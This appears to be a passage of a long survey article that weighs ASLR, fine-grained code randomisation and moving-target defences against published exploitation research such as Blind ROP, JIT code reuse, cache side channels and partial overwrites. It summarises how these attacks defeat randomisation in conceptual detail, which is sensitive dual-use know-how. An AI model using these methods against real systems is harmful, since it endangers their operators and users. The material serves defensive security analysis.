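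Some of this weakness comes from settings. Rafael Aquini (2024), in a Linux kernel patch, acknowledged that large libraries lose entropy and noted that administrators can compensate by raising the number of random bits. The patch added a build option to use the maximum by default. On 64-bit MIPS processors the default is only 12 bits, so an attacker can try all 4,096 layouts within a day even if each try takes 20 seconds. For that reason, a developer proposed raising it to 18 bits in March 2026. Huacai Chen (2026), in the mailing-list thread *MIPS: Increase default mmap randomization bits for 64-bit*, preferred to keep the low default for performance and let administrators raise it.

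### Guessing one byte at a time

The formulas above apply only if each guess is entirely right or entirely wrong. *Hacking Blind* (Bittau, Belay and colleagues, 2014) showed that the search is much easier when an attacker can test part of an address.

Blind ROP requires a stack overflow that the attacker can stop at an exact byte. The attacker overwrites only the first byte of the stored return address. If the new byte matches the old one, the server carries on; otherwise it usually crashes. Finding the right value takes at most 256 tries, and 128 on average. The attacker then keeps that byte and moves on to the next.

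A 64-bit address has eight bytes, but on average three of them are predictable. Guessing the other five one at a time takes 5 × 128 = 640 tries, compared with 134 million for guessing 28 bits at once, because the attacker adds up the work for each byte instead of multiplying it. The same method reveals the stack canary, a random value that compilers place in front of the return address to detect overflows.

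Once the tool had an address, it looked for gadgets by jumping to one location after another and watching whether the server crashed, hung or kept going. It eventually found enough gadgets to make the server send its own program file over the network. The whole attack took 2,401 requests and one minute against the web server nginx. It took 3,851 requests and 20 minutes against the MySQL database, mainly because MySQL was slow to restart. It also worked in five minutes on a server that a colleague had written and kept secret.

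This is a problem for Franz's plan to give every user a different binary, because these attackers never had a copy of the binary. Bittau and colleagues conclude that keeping a program secret or randomising it can slow such an attack but not prevent it.

A server can defeat this method by choosing a new layout after every crash, provided that all its code moves. The bytes the attacker has found are then useless, and the expected number of tries rises from 640 back to 2^28, about 420,000 times as many. Shacham and colleagues' finding that a changing layout adds only one bit holds for all-or-nothing guesses, but it badly understates the benefit when a failed guess reveals part of the answer. MySQL did choose a new layout each time it restarted, but the attack succeeded because the main MySQL program stayed at a fixed address.

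### Crashes as a warning

Nearly every wrong guess crashes something, so PaX's developers suggested adding a monitor that detects repeated crashes and reacts to them. Shacham and colleagues doubted this would work. If the monitor shuts the server down, anyone who can crash it can take it offline, and by one estimate from 2000 an hour offline cost Amazon about $180,000. If the monitor alerts an administrator instead, the attack may be over in less than four minutes, before anyone responds. Blocking the attacker's address doesn't help when the guesses come from thousands of hijacked machines.

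They also pointed out that if the monitor reacts to ten crashes a minute, the attacker can make nine guesses a minute. At that rate, the attack takes an average of only two and a half days with 16 bits, but 28 years with 28 bits. A limit on crashes is therefore much more useful with high entropy, as long as the attacker has to guess the whole address at once. The 640 tries of the byte-by-byte search take only 71 minutes at the same rate.

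The security patch set grsecurity makes a server wait 30 seconds after a crash before starting a replacement process. Bittau and colleagues calculated that, with this delay, a version of their attack tuned for nginx, which needs about 1,000 requests, would take roughly eight hours. The administrators of a small site might not notice such an attack overnight.

Crashes are also hard to interpret. In 2002 Apache's developers said a flaw could crash 32-bit servers but not let an attacker run code on them, and had to correct themselves after someone published a working exploit.

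### One try at each of a million machines

An attacker who wants many machines, and doesn't care which, can try each of them once. With 16 random bits, each try has a 1 in 65,536 chance of success. Attacking a million machines would therefore capture about 15 and crash nearly all the rest. Without randomisation, the same exploit could capture them all. With 28 bits, the attacker would have only about a 1 in 270 chance of capturing even one.

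The attacker makes as many tries per captured machine as against a single machine that changes its layout after each failure, but each victim sees only one crash, which its owner will probably ignore. A vendor that collects crash reports from all its users, however, would see almost a million similar crashes, and the reports might point to the flaw. Coffman and Gearhart (2019), in *Diversity as an Enabler for Cyber Resilience*, list crashes and unusual log entries among the signs that can expose an attacker who faces diverse software.

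Defenders have to collect crash reports somewhere the attacker can't reach. Bittau and colleagues noted that nginx logs every crash, but that an intruder who takes over one of its processes could erase the log.

### When a worm dies out

A small change in a worm's success rate can determine whether it spreads at all. Epidemiologists measure spread with the reproduction number, R, the average number of new cases that each case causes. For a worm, R is the average number of machines that each infected machine infects before someone cleans or disconnects it, counted early in the outbreak while most targets are still uninfected.

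If only one machine in k is open to the worm's exploit, only one in k of the attempts that would have worked in a monoculture succeed, and R falls to R/k. Take a worm with R = 10:

- With k = 4, the reproduction number is 2.5. The worm still spreads, but more slowly. One infected machine leads to about 9,500 new infections in the tenth round instead of 10 billion (if there were that many machines to infect), and at least three-quarters of the population is safe.
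- With k = 20, it is 0.5. Each infected machine causes half a new infection on average, so an outbreak that starts with one machine reaches about two in total before it dies out.

The outbreak dies out when k is greater than R, but this depends on several assumptions. The first is that the worm carries only one exploit. If it carries m exploits, each for a different variant, the reproduction number is mR/k, so ten exploits would raise it from 0.5 to 5. A worm that can quickly adapt its exploit to each variant, perhaps with the help of AI, is not bound by this limit.

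The model also holds only if the variants are well mixed. If a company installs the same variant on all its machines, a worm that infects one can use the same exploit on the rest. A few machines with very many connections may also keep an outbreak going even when the average machine infects fewer than one other.

Finally, a machine that resists the first attempt must also resist later ones. That assumption is reasonable for variants that need different exploits, but not for ASLR, where a worm can keep guessing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a worm probes 100 addresses a second, that one address in 50,000 belongs to a vulnerable server, and that someone cleans each infected machine after a day. The worm finds a vulnerable server every 500 seconds, so R, the number of machines each infected machine goes on to infect, is about 173. If the worm makes one guess at each server's 16-bit layout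 and moves on, R falls to 0.003 and the worm dies out. If it stays with each server until a guess succeeds, it needs another 216 seconds per victim, and R is still about 121.

This helps explain why Shacham and colleagues concluded that, on 32-bit machines, the only benefit of randomisation like PaX's was slowing worms a little. Crash reports might still help, because if they lead defenders to clean infected machines in half the time, R also falls by half.

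### Why bits and gadget counts can mislead

Entropy is a convenient way to compare defences, but it depends on the attack as well as the layout. An attacker on the Apache server who had to guess a stack address and a library address together faced 40 bits of entropy. One who could find them separately faced about 25. Shacham and colleagues faced only 16, because they used a pointer already on the stack and so didn't have to guess a stack address. An information leak can reduce the entropy to zero.

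Attackers can also make a correct guess more likely by filling memory with copies of what they need to find. *The Illusion of Randomness* describes a 2023 attack on the part of Linux that loads programs, in which the attacker filled up to 6 MB of memory with copies of the same text. This raised the chance of success to 1 in 4,096 per try, so at 300 tries a second the attack would take about 14 seconds.

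Entropy can also overstate an attacker's work when some positions are more likely than others. The usual formula, due to Claude Shannon, is the sum of -p × log2(p) over all positions, where p is the probability of each one. If a program loads at one favourite address half the time and otherwise picks evenly from about a million others (2^20), its entropy is 11 bits. That suggests about a thousand tries, but an attacker who tries the favourite address first succeeds half the time on that guess. On Windows 11, some positions for dynamically allocated memory are more likely than others, so an attacker would start with those.

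For fine-grained randomisation, researchers often count surviving gadgets instead. Coffman and Gearhart compiled 100 variants of each of more than 100 small Unix programs and counted the gadgets that survived in every variant in a group. With function shuffling, 26% survived in groups of two and 8% in larger groups. With each of the other methods they tested, fewer than 5% survived in the larger groups.

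Even these low survival rates can leave an attacker with enough gadgets, because many attacks need only about 10 to 20 different ones. In a program with 10,000 gadgets, a survival rate of 3% leaves 300. Homescu and colleagues reported that their compiler affected up to 99.99% of gadgets, which would leave one in a program of that size. Even then, a defender can't tell from the count whether the survivors are the ones an attacker needs, or how hard it would be to adapt the exploit to the gadgets that have moved.

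Coffman and Gearhart argue that a measure of diversity should reflect how far one exploit can be reused across a population of variants. They note that researchers have no accepted method for measuring this, and propose testing real exploits on diversified copies of programs with known flaws. *HAVE* (2026) reports similar measurements, giving an exploit's success rate and the time it takes at three levels of protection. The results differ between exploits in a way that a figure for entropy alone would not show. At the highest level, which included a randomised main program, a stack overflow exploit that had always worked on the least protected version failed in all 100 trials. An exploit for a different kind of flaw, which let the attacker read addresses from memory, still succeeded 33% of the time.

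A trial has to allow at least as many tries as a real attacker would have, because an attack that fails every time in a short trial may still succeed with more tries. *HAVE* calculates that 100 failures out of 100 are compatible with a true success rate as high as 3.7%. Blind guesses at a 16-bit layout would fail 100 times in a row more than 99% of the time, yet the attack on Apache broke such a layout in minutes.

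Coffman and Gearhart also want to know how an attacker's effort changes from one victim to the next. Ideally, each new variant would take as much effort to attack as the first. They expect the effort to stay level at first and then fall as attackers discover what the variants have in common, until diversity provides no further benefit.

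## What happens when the attacker can learn the layout?

Some flaws let an attacker read memory as well as corrupt it, so an exploit can look up the victim's layout instead of guessing it, then calculate the addresses it needs. The same exploit works on every copy, however much the copies differ, because it adapts to each layout as it runs. In the formula D + kA + cN, the attacker develops this ability once, as part of D, and A falls almost to zero.

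A running program's layout is hard to keep secret because every return address on the stack and every function pointer on the heap reveals part of it. Larsen and colleagues observed in 2014 that information leaks were becoming crucial to code-reuse attacks. Yet leaks and side channels were the only kinds of attack in their survey against which researchers had not yet studied diversity.

### From one pointer to the whole program

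*Just-In-Time Code Reuse* (Snow, Monrose and colleagues, 2013) describes an attack on Internet Explorer 8 through a known buffer overflow. A browser stores each text string together with its length. The researchers' web page used the overflow to replace one string's length with a huge number. This let a script on the page read memory far beyond the end of the string, including a function pointer from a nearby button.

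Against ordinary ASLR, that one pointer is enough, because every distance inside a module stays the same. Fine-grained randomisation is supposed to limit the damage to one function or block. But its designers had mostly assumed that an attacker would learn only one address, and Snow and colleagues could use the same flaw as often as they liked. Their script worked in four steps:

1. It started from the leaked pointer. Memory is divided into pages of 4,096 bytes, so if one address on a page is valid, the script can read the whole page without causing a crash.
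2. It disassembled the page and followed the calls and jumps to other pages, which it read in the same way.
3. It searched these pages for gadgets, and for two Windows functions that can look up any other function by name.
4. It compiled the attacker's program into a chain of the gadgets it had found, then ran the chain.

The whole attack ran in JavaScript inside the victim's browser. Against Internet Explorer 8, it took 22.5 seconds and found the gadgets it needed within 50 pages. Two further tests used Internet Explorer 10 with a plugin that the researchers had deliberately made vulnerable. These took 15.4 seconds with a flaw that revealed memory slowly and 2.3 seconds with one that revealed it faster.

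The attack could work from most starting pointers. Snow and colleagues took a snapshot of Internet Explorer's memory and tried each of its 7,398 code pages as a starting point. They could build a working chain from 78% of them, and 67% also supplied a gadget that many exploits need to get started.

They also ran the randomiser by Pappas and colleagues on 52 libraries that Internet Explorer commonly loads. The script found slightly more gadgets in the randomised libraries than in the originals, because changing the code destroys some gadgets and creates others. Counts of surviving gadgets are therefore of little use for judging a defence against this attack. The attack needs enough gadgets in the victim's copy, whether or not the attacker's copy has the same ones.

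The experiment has two gaps. Snow and colleagues tested the randomised libraries only from a memory snapshot, because whole applications crashed after being randomised. Their script also recognised calls to the two Windows functions by their exact instructions, so it would fail if a tool had rewritten every call. They suggested looser matching, as antivirus programs use for malware that changes its form. Despite these gaps, fine-grained randomisation seems unlikely to stop an attacker who can read code at will.

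### Making code unreadable

One defence is to stop attackers from reading the code. A processor has to fetch instructions to execute them, but a program rarely needs to read its own instructions as data. If the operating system marks code pages as execute-only, any attempt to read them as data causes a fault.

*Readactor* (Crane, Liebchen and colleagues, 2015) showed that an attacker can get around weaker attempts to hide the layout. Oxymoron, an earlier defence, hid the references between code pages so that an attacker could not follow them. But the stack and heap, which must remain readable, also contain code pointers. Crane and colleagues found 144 of these in Internet Explorer 8, leading to 74 code pages that together held enough gadgets for an attack. Function shuffling remains weak even when all the code is unreadable, because one leaked pointer still reveals where all of a function's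 gadgets are.

Readactor therefore protects both the code and the pointers to it. It makes code pages executable but not readable by using a feature that Intel designed for virtual machines, since the ordinary page permissions on these processors could not do this. The compiler first separates data from code, so the program never needs to read a code page.

Readactor hides the pointers behind trampolines, which are single jump instructions in execute-only memory. The diversified function in the earlier example starts at 5230 and has a gadget at 523D. Readactor might put a jump to 5230 at address 9010, and store 9010 wherever the program would have stored 5230. An attacker who finds 9010 on the heap can use it to run the whole function, but cannot work out where the gadget is. The compiler shuffles the trampolines separately from the functions, so the order of the trampolines doesn't reveal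 the order of the functions.

Crane and colleagues tested Readactor on V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, after adding a flaw that let a script read and write any memory. Their attack worked on the ordinary engine, but the protected one stopped the script when it tried to read code. Readactor slowed a set of demanding benchmark programs by 6.4% on average.

Other researchers tried different ways to keep code secret. Braden, Crane and colleagues developed a leak-resistant system for mobile devices in 2016. Two systems, Heisenbyte and NEAR, let an attacker read code but destroyed what was read so that it could no longer run. Snow and others later defeated this approach. A process often loads the same code more than once, so they could read one copy and run the other.

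### Using a pointer without knowing where it leads

Crane and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker who finds a trampoline can still call the function behind it. Two years later, six of Readactor's eight authors joined Rudd, Skowyra and others to turn this weakness into a working attack, described in *Address-Oblivious Code Reuse* (2017). Trampolines hide where a function is but not which function it is, because every copy of the program still stores its pointers in the same places. An attacker can run an unprotected copy, note where it keeps the pointer to a useful function, and read the same place in the victim's memory to find the matching trampoline.

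Timing is difficult because the contents of the stack change constantly. Rudd and colleagues first attacked the web server nginx, in a common configuration with several threads, or parallel lines of execution. They changed a lock variable in memory so that one thread froze just after making a request to the kernel, which gave them time to read its stack. To find the moment when nginx was opening a file, they requested a web page with a unique made-up name and looked for that name in the frozen thread's memory. On average, they found it after fewer than 50 freezes.

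Rudd and colleagues also needed a way to call several functions in a row. nginx already had one, because its threads run in a loop, taking tasks from a queue and calling the function named in each task. They added forged tasks containing the trampolines they had identified to the queue, and nginx ran them. Shuffling the instructions could not prevent this, because the attack used the loop as its programmers had written it.

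All three exploits, two against nginx and one against Apache, took control while Readactor was fully active. The exploits assumed memory-corruption flaws like those already known in the two servers. Freezing a thread made the attack easier but was not essential. About 12 of 2,500 stack samples from a normally running nginx showed the file-opening call, which was enough to identify it reliably.

Rudd and colleagues found that execute-only memory was hard to enforce. Page permissions apply when a program reads memory, but not when a disk controller copies it directly, and an attacker may be able to turn an ordinary file operation into a direct copy by changing one stored setting. Of the 16 servers and databases they examined, 10 kept this setting where an attacker could change it. Linux also gives every process a special file through which it can read its own memory regardless of permissions.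 This file is part of a larger system of files, and many standard tools would break without that system.

Some researchers have concluded that preventing every kind of layout leak is close to impossible, and that defenders should prefer enforcing rules on how a program runs to randomising its layout. Control-flow integrity, for example, checks that each jump or return goes to a permitted destination. It doesn't depend on a secret layout, so an attacker gains much less by reading memory.

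Stefan Brunthaler, one of the two Readactor authors who had not worked on the attack, disagreed. In *R2C* (2023), he and Felix Berlakovich argued that the attack had exposed only the weakness of randomising code while leaving data in predictable places. Their compiler also shuffles global variables and the contents of stack frames, and it surrounds each return address with decoys that look the same but lead to traps. With ten decoys for each real address, an attacker who has to pick out four real ones succeeds with probability (1/11)^4, or about 1 in 15,000. Each call always uses the same decoys, because otherwise an attacker could compare two snapshots of the stack and pick out the one address that had not changed.

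R2C slowed benchmark programs by 6.6% to 8.5%. It relies on execute-only memory to keep the code secret, but compatibility problems prevented Berlakovich and Brunthaler from measuring the two together. They also described a remaining weakness in servers that restart after a crash. An attacker can tell the real return address from the decoys by overwriting one suspected address at a time and seeing whether the server crashes, instead of having to guess four at once.

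Rudd and colleagues had already considered randomising data, and expected that an attacker who could read and write it might learn its layout too. R2C makes their published attacks much harder, but does not remove the underlying problem that a program must be able to find and use its own pointers. Encryption does not remove it either. Rudd and colleagues noted that an attacker can copy an encrypted pointer and use it elsewhere without decrypting it. Hardware schemes such as LIPPEN therefore have to prevent reuse as well as reading. One way is to tie each pointer to where it is stored, but an earlier software scheme that did this slowed programs by 52% on average.

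Enforcement has meanwhile reached ordinary products. Berlakovich and Brunthaler mention that the LLVM compiler, Microsoft and Intel support control-flow integrity. This protection also has gaps, because a compiler can't always tell exactly which destinations a jump should have and so permits too many. A forged task that calls a permitted function would pass the check. Berlakovich and Brunthaler therefore see the two kinds of defence as complementary. Another response to leaks is to change the layout before the attacker can use what they have read.

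### Leaks through the processor

An attacker may be able to learn the layout through a side channel, without a flaw that reads memory. A side channel reveals a secret through some effect of using that secret, such as the time an operation takes. In *ASLR on the Line* (2017), Gras, Razavi and colleagues used one to find addresses in Firefox and Chrome on Linux. The victim only had to open a web page containing the attacker's JavaScript.

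The attack exploits the way a processor translates the virtual addresses a program uses into physical locations in memory. On the 64-bit Intel processors in the main experiments, 12 bits of a virtual address give the position within a page. The other 36 form four groups of nine, and each group selects one of 512 entries in a table. The entry in the first table leads to the second table, and so on until the fourth gives the physical page. An attacker who learns which entries were selected therefore knows those 36 bits of the secret address.

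When the processor reads these entries, it keeps copies in its cache, a small, fast memory that the attacker's script also uses. The cache stores data in 64-byte lines. Each entry is 8 bytes, so a line holds eight entries and each table fills 64 lines. The script clears one possible line position from the cache, makes the browser use the target address, and measures how long the access takes. If it is slow, the processor probably needed an entry from that position.

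Finding the right line out of 64 reveals six of the nine bits in a group. To find the other three, the script tries addresses further and further on until the processor moves to the next line. If it moves after three entries, for example, the original entry was the sixth of the eight in its line.

Browser makers had already made JavaScript's clock less precise to prevent attacks like this. VUSec, the research group behind the attack, says it built two new timers to get around the restriction. In Firefox, the attack could find the addresses of both data and code in 150 seconds, despite 28 bits of entropy, and without causing any crashes for a monitor to notice. It got the last bit right in only six of ten trials. In Chrome, it recovered 33 of the 35 random bits of a data address in eight of ten trials.

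Gras and colleagues then put an old flaw back into Firefox and showed that the addresses they had found were enough to take control without a separate information leak. The attack worked on all 11 processor models they tried, from Intel, AMD and ARM-based manufacturers, although two bits of the address remained unknown on the older ARM designs.

The script can find only the addresses of things it can make the browser use, such as the script's own data and compiled code. It does not reveal the order of instructions in a shuffled library. Even so, Gras and colleagues concluded that ASLR is fundamentally flawed wherever a program runs untrusted scripts. They proposed ways to limit the attack but not eliminate it, because keeping these tables out of the cache would slow the processor too much.

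The kernel is an easier target for someone who can already run a program on the machine, because Linux chooses among only 512 positions for it. In 2016, Daniel Gruss and others bypassed this randomisation, known as KASLR, by timing prefetch instructions, which are used to load data early. These instructions don't crash the program if the address is forbidden, but the time they take depends on whether anything is there, so an attacker can test one position after another. *Demoting Security* (2025) describes a similar attack using a newer Intel cache instruction.

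Meltdown, disclosed in 2018, went further and revealed the contents of kernel memory. To save time, processors execute some instructions speculatively, before determining whether the program should run them. On vulnerable processors, a program could briefly use a forbidden byte from the kernel before the permission check stopped it. The processor discarded the result, but the byte had already affected which data was in the cache, so the program could recover the byte by timing memory accesses. Operating system developers responded by removing most of the kernel from the page tables that the processor uses while running ordinary programs.

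Hardware leaks are still a problem. *SplittingSecrets* (2026) proposes a compiler defence against leaks through a newer kind of prefetcher that decides what to load partly from the values in a program's data. Readactor excluded cache and timing leaks from its scope, and R2C excluded side channels.

### Changing only part of an address

Some attackers don't need to learn the full address, because they change only the part that is not random. ASLR moves modules by whole pages, so the lowest 12 bits of every address stay the same. Intel processors store the lowest byte of an address first, so a short overflow can overwrite a pointer's lowest bytes without changing the rest.

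In the earlier example, the printing function was at 8450 in the attacker's copy and at 7AB450 in the victim's. If an attacker changes the last byte of a pointer to this function from 50 to 90, the pointer becomes 7AB490 and leads to code 64 bytes further on. This works whatever the shift, because the shift never changes the last byte. Overwriting two bytes lets the attacker choose among 65,536 addresses instead of 256, but four of the 16 bits are random, so the attack has a 1 in 16 chance of success.

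Göktaş, Kollenda and colleagues (2018) extended this method to whole code-reuse attacks in *Position-Independent Code Reuse*. A partial overwrite works even against perfect leak protection, because the attacker never reads an address. Much of the research at the time tried to detect or prevent leaks, on the assumption that ASLR would then be secure.

Defenders can respond by randomising smaller pieces of code. In *The Leakage-Resilience Dilemma*, Ward, Skowyra and colleagues examined defences that shuffle code one page at a time. These leave the code within each page in its usual order, so an attacker can still overwrite part of an address to reach known code on the same page. R2C shuffles functions and also changes the code inside them, so nearby code is unpredictable. It also adds decoy return addresses, and an attacker who can't tell which address is real may have to alter all of them.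 However, Berlakovich and Brunthaler acknowledged that if a server keeps restarting with the same layout, an attacker could still use partial overwrites to guess it.

### Attacks that don't depend on where code is

A data-only attack changes a program's data without changing its control flow. For example, if an overflow changes the permissions in a user record, the program runs its normal code and grants the attacker an administrator's rights. Randomising the data rather than the code may help, but only if the attacker can't find the permissions in some other way. Berlakovich and Brunthaler say that R2C offers less protection against data-only attacks than defences designed for them.

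An attacker who can read a server's memory may not need to run any code on it, because the leaked data is sometimes all they want. Larsen and colleagues give the examples of credit card numbers, login details and encryption keys.

Randomising a program with a compiler doesn't stop attacks on logic errors either. Suppose a website shows customers their invoices without checking who is asking, so anyone can see another customer's invoice by changing the number in the web address. As with cross-site scripting, every variant keeps the mistake, so the same request works on all of them.

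In SQL injection, an attack on web applications, a database runs part of a visitor's text as a command. Randomising the SQL keywords can prevent this, but randomising the memory layout of the web server or the database cannot, because the attacker never uses a memory address.

An attacker with a stolen password doesn't need a software flaw. They can log in as the user would, because every variant has to accept the password for the real user to get in.

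The share of real intrusions that involve these attacks is hard to estimate. Breach statistics usually record how an attacker got in, for example with a stolen password, through a deceptive email or by exploiting a vulnerability. Intrusions that used stolen passwords can be excluded, because a random layout can't stop them. But the figure for exploited vulnerabilities usually combines memory corruption with injection and missing permission checks, so it gives little indication of how many of those intrusions a random layout could have stopped.

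## Does it help to keep changing a system while it runs?

Re-randomisation means choosing a new random layout while a program runs or each time it restarts. It at most doubles the expected work for attackers who have to guess a whole address. It does far more against leaks, because a leaked address is useless once the code has moved. Researchers call any method that works this way a moving-target defence, whether it changes a program's memory layout, a server's network address or the operating system underneath.

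Let P be the time between changes, and L the time an attacker needs to get from learning a secret to using it. The secret is always out of date by the time the attacker uses it if

P < L

If a system changes its layout every P seconds and an attacker needs L seconds to use a leaked secret, then when P is longer than L, the probability that a secret leaked at a random moment stays valid long enough to use is 1 − L/P. An attack that takes a tenth of a second succeeds nine times in ten if the layout changes every second, and eight times in ten if it changes every half-second. Changing more often therefore helps little until P is close to the fastest attacker's L.

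An early system for Minix 3, a research operating system, could change its layout as often as once a second. Bigelow, Hobson and colleagues (2015), in *Timely Rerandomization for Mitigating Memory Disclosures*, objected that a remote attacker can leak memory and send an exploit within a second, even if the attack takes several network round trips.

### Finding every pointer

The operating system can easily make a running program's code appear at a new address by editing the page tables, without copying the code. It is harder to update the old addresses that the program has stored on the stack, on the heap and in registers. If the defence misses one, the program will probably crash the next time it uses that pointer. If the defence changes an ordinary number that only looks like an address, it corrupts the program's data.

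Bigelow and colleagues built a system called TASR, which relies on a modified compiler to find the pointers:

1. During compilation, the compiler records where the program will keep its code pointers at each instruction. It also adds code that maintains a list of the code pointers on the heap.
2. When a change is due, the kernel pauses the program and picks a new random address for each module.
3. The kernel inserts a small routine into the program's memory. The routine works back through the stack one frame at a time, looks up which code pointers each frame holds, and corrects them. It also corrects those in registers, global variables and the heap list.
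4. The kernel removes the routine, edits the page tables and lets the program continue.

In the earlier example, ASLR had shifted a module by 7A3000, so its printing function was at 7AB450. If TASR changes the shift to 51C000, it has to update every stored pointer to that function from 7AB450 to 524450. An attacker who read the old pointer would look for the hidden gadget at 7A4007, but it is now at 51D007.

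TASR moves only code and leaves data where ASLR first put it. Most of the programs in its tests had between 140 and 230 code pointers to correct at each move, whereas a large program may have millions of data pointers. C also lets programmers store a data pointer as an ordinary integer and do arithmetic on it, so a compiler can't always tell which numbers are addresses.

### Changing on an event or on a clock

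TASR avoids the race between P and L by tying each change to the program's input and output. A remote attacker can learn only from the program's output and act only through its input. The kernel records when the program produces output and moves the code before the program receives its next input, so a leaked address is out of date before the attacker can use it, however fast the attacker is.

Bigelow and colleagues tested this with the Blind ROP attack on a version of nginx that had a real buffer overflow. The attack failed at the first of its six stages because the code moved with every request, which made the address the attacker had found useless. The method doesn't suit browsers, because a malicious script runs inside the browser's own process and can read an address and use it without any output in between.

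*Shuffler* (Williams-King, Gobieski and colleagues, 2016) instead moves every function to a new position on a timer, typically every 20 to 50 milliseconds. It replaces each function pointer with an index into a hidden table, so that after a move it can update the table rather than every pointer. Return addresses stay on the stack, encrypted, and each thread rewrites its own. A background thread prepares the next copy of the code while the program keeps running, which cuts the interruption at each move from 15 milliseconds to 0.06.

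Williams-King and colleagues compared their interval with published just-in-time attacks, which took between 2.3 and 378 seconds. The layout would change at least 46 times during even the fastest attack. Distance also slows attackers. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so with an interval of 20 milliseconds, an attacker more than 2,000 km away could not receive a leak and reply before the layout changed.

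Most of the time in those attacks goes to searching for gadgets, a step some attackers can skip. In Shuffler's design, a function keeps the same index when it moves, so an attacker who copied an index from memory could probably still call the function, much as Rudd and colleagues did with Readactor's trampolines. Shortening P doesn't help if the attacker's information stays valid.

### Building the changes into a processor

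*Morpheus* (Gallagher, Biernacki and colleagues, 2019) moved re-randomisation into hardware. Its processor design attaches a two-bit tag to every 64-bit word of memory, marking it as code, a code pointer, a data pointer or other data. The processor updates the tags as it calculates, so it can always locate the pointers.

Morpheus shifts the addresses of code and data by two separate random amounts of 60 bits each. It also encrypts code, code pointers and data pointers in memory, using a different 128-bit key for each. Together these make 504 random bits. Every 50 milliseconds the processor chooses new values and works through memory from the lowest address to the highest, updating code and pointers. A register records the address it has reached. The processor uses the new keys below that address and the old keys above it, so the program can keep running during the update.

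The processor also starts a change early if it detects something suspicious, such as arithmetic on a code pointer. A harmless program that does this only slows down a little, so false alarms are acceptable.

| | TASR | Shuffler | Morpheus |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it changes | Before the first input after any output | Every 20–50 ms | Every 50 ms, or sooner if it detects suspicious activity |
| Average slowdown on benchmarks | 2.1% | 14.9% at 50 ms | 0.84% at 50 ms, in simulation |
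| Worst slowdown | 10.1% | 45% | 6.71% |
| Evidence against attacks | Stopped Blind ROP on nginx | Interval far shorter than published attack times | Stopped seven types of attack in simulation |
| What stays the same | Data addresses, distances inside a module | Data addresses, function indices | Distances between pieces of code, data other than pointers |

TASR's slowdown is probably much larger in practice. The benchmark programs rarely took input after producing output, and the one with the worst slowdown, a chess program, moved its code only twice. A web server would move its code with almost every request, and Bigelow and colleagues did not measure the resulting slowdown. They also compiled both the protected and unprotected programs with settings that preserve debugging information but make the code slower. Gallagher and colleagues put TASR's slowdown at 30–40% compared with normally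 optimised code.

Shuffler's figure also leaves out some of the overhead, since its background thread needs its own processor time. Jelesnianski et al. (2022) criticised such designs for relying on background threads and considered them poorly suited to large systems. Morpheus needs a new chip. Austin's slide presentation, *Morpheus*, gave early estimates of 8% more chip area and 2.5% more power.

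To find out how long an attack on Morpheus might take, Gallagher and colleagues weakened it by turning off the regular changes and the detector and using fewer keys. Without encryption or shifted addresses, an attacker could find a useful function in 0.01 seconds, well within the 50-millisecond interval between changes. Encryption alone raised this to 98.6 seconds, shifting alone to 152, and both together to 251. Frequent changes work in Morpheus only because encryption and shifting make L so long.

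The 251 seconds include 150 for the cache-timing attack by Gras and colleagues, and a faster side channel would reduce that part. The remaining 101 seconds alone are still about 2,000 times the interval. But this estimate covers only one line of attack, devised by the defence's designers.

### Morpheus in a public bug hunt

In 2020, DARPA, the US military research agency that funded Morpheus, paid outside security researchers to attack several experimental processor designs. According to DARPA's *FETT*, a page about the event, more than 580 people spent over 13,000 hours on it between July and October and found 10 valid vulnerabilities across all the designs. Morpheus protected a mock medical database that participants attacked remotely, and it was the second most popular target, as DBusiness' *U-M Computer Chip MORPHEUS Defeats 500+ Hackers* reported. Its designers said nobody broke into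 Morpheus.

This is better evidence than a simulation, because the attackers were skilled and independent and had money to gain. It is hard to say how much better, since DARPA's total of 13,000 hours covers every design, not just Morpheus. The test also didn't include a version of Morpheus with the regular changes turned off, so we can't separate their effect from that of encryption.

DARPA asked participants in the bug hunt to attack through software and look for the kinds of weakness that the new hardware was meant to block. Its programme manager, quoted by Executive Gov (2021), said most of the bug reports did not come from exploiting the vulnerable applications that DARPA had supplied. Gallagher and colleagues did not design Morpheus to stop side-channel attacks, and it does not encrypt ordinary data such as a user's permissions. The bug hunt is therefore weak evidence about side-channel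 attacks and attacks on ordinary data.

### Changing network addresses and ports

Okhravi, Streilein and Bauer (2016) say that moving-target techniques can do three things: randomise parts of a system so that attacks are less likely to succeed, change the system over time so that attacks stop working sooner, and diversify a group of machines so that an attack damages fewer of them. Changing network addresses mainly serves the second purpose.

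Every machine on a network has an address, and every service on a machine has a port number between 0 and 65,535. Attackers usually scan a network first to learn where its services are, and may come back days later. If the services have moved by then, the attackers have to scan again. Legitimate users need a way to follow the services, such as a schedule that their software calculates from a shared secret, or a gateway that redirects them.

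The protection from moving a service depends heavily on how many ports or addresses it could use. An attacker who sends 10,000 probes a second (an invented but modest rate) can check every port on a machine in under seven seconds, so changing the port once a minute leaves plenty of time to attack. With IPv6, one local network can have 2^64 addresses, and checking them all at that rate would take 58 million years. But a fixed random address would be almost as hard to find by scanning. Changing the address helps mainly when an attacker has learned it some other way, for example from a log file.

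Public websites gain little from moving, because their addresses have to be public. Moving a service also doesn't stop a worm that sends its exploit with the first message, as Slammer did. The worm doesn't use old information, so L is practically zero. The service still has the same flaws at its new address, so an attacker who reaches it there can exploit them.

### Rotating among operating systems

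A defender can also keep moving a service between operating systems, so that an exploit for one of them works only part of the time. Okhravi, Riordan and Carter (2014), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Dynamic Platform Techniques as a Defensive Mechanism*, found that this can make the service less secure.

Suppose a service can run on five platforms, and an attacker has an exploit for one of them. If the defender picks a platform at random and stays on it, the exploit has a one in five chance of working. If the service instead moves to the next platform every minute, it reaches the weak one within five minutes. This guarantees success for an attacker who needs control for only 30 seconds, perhaps to steal a password, but stops one who needs two minutes without interruption.

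Okhravi and colleagues experimented with a system called Talent, which pauses a program, saves its state and resumes it on another platform. The program moved at random among up to five platforms (four versions of Linux plus FreeBSD) and stayed on each for 40 to 60 seconds. Two real exploits became available at random times. One worked on a single platform and the other on two, and each hit every susceptible platform at once, including those the program wasn't running on. The team ran 300 trials of 15 minutes for each number of platforms.

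Adding platforms reduced the attacker's success when the attacker needed more than 120 seconds of continuous control, but increased it when the attacker needed between 60 and 120 seconds. The results were so unexpected that the researchers at first suspected a data collection error.

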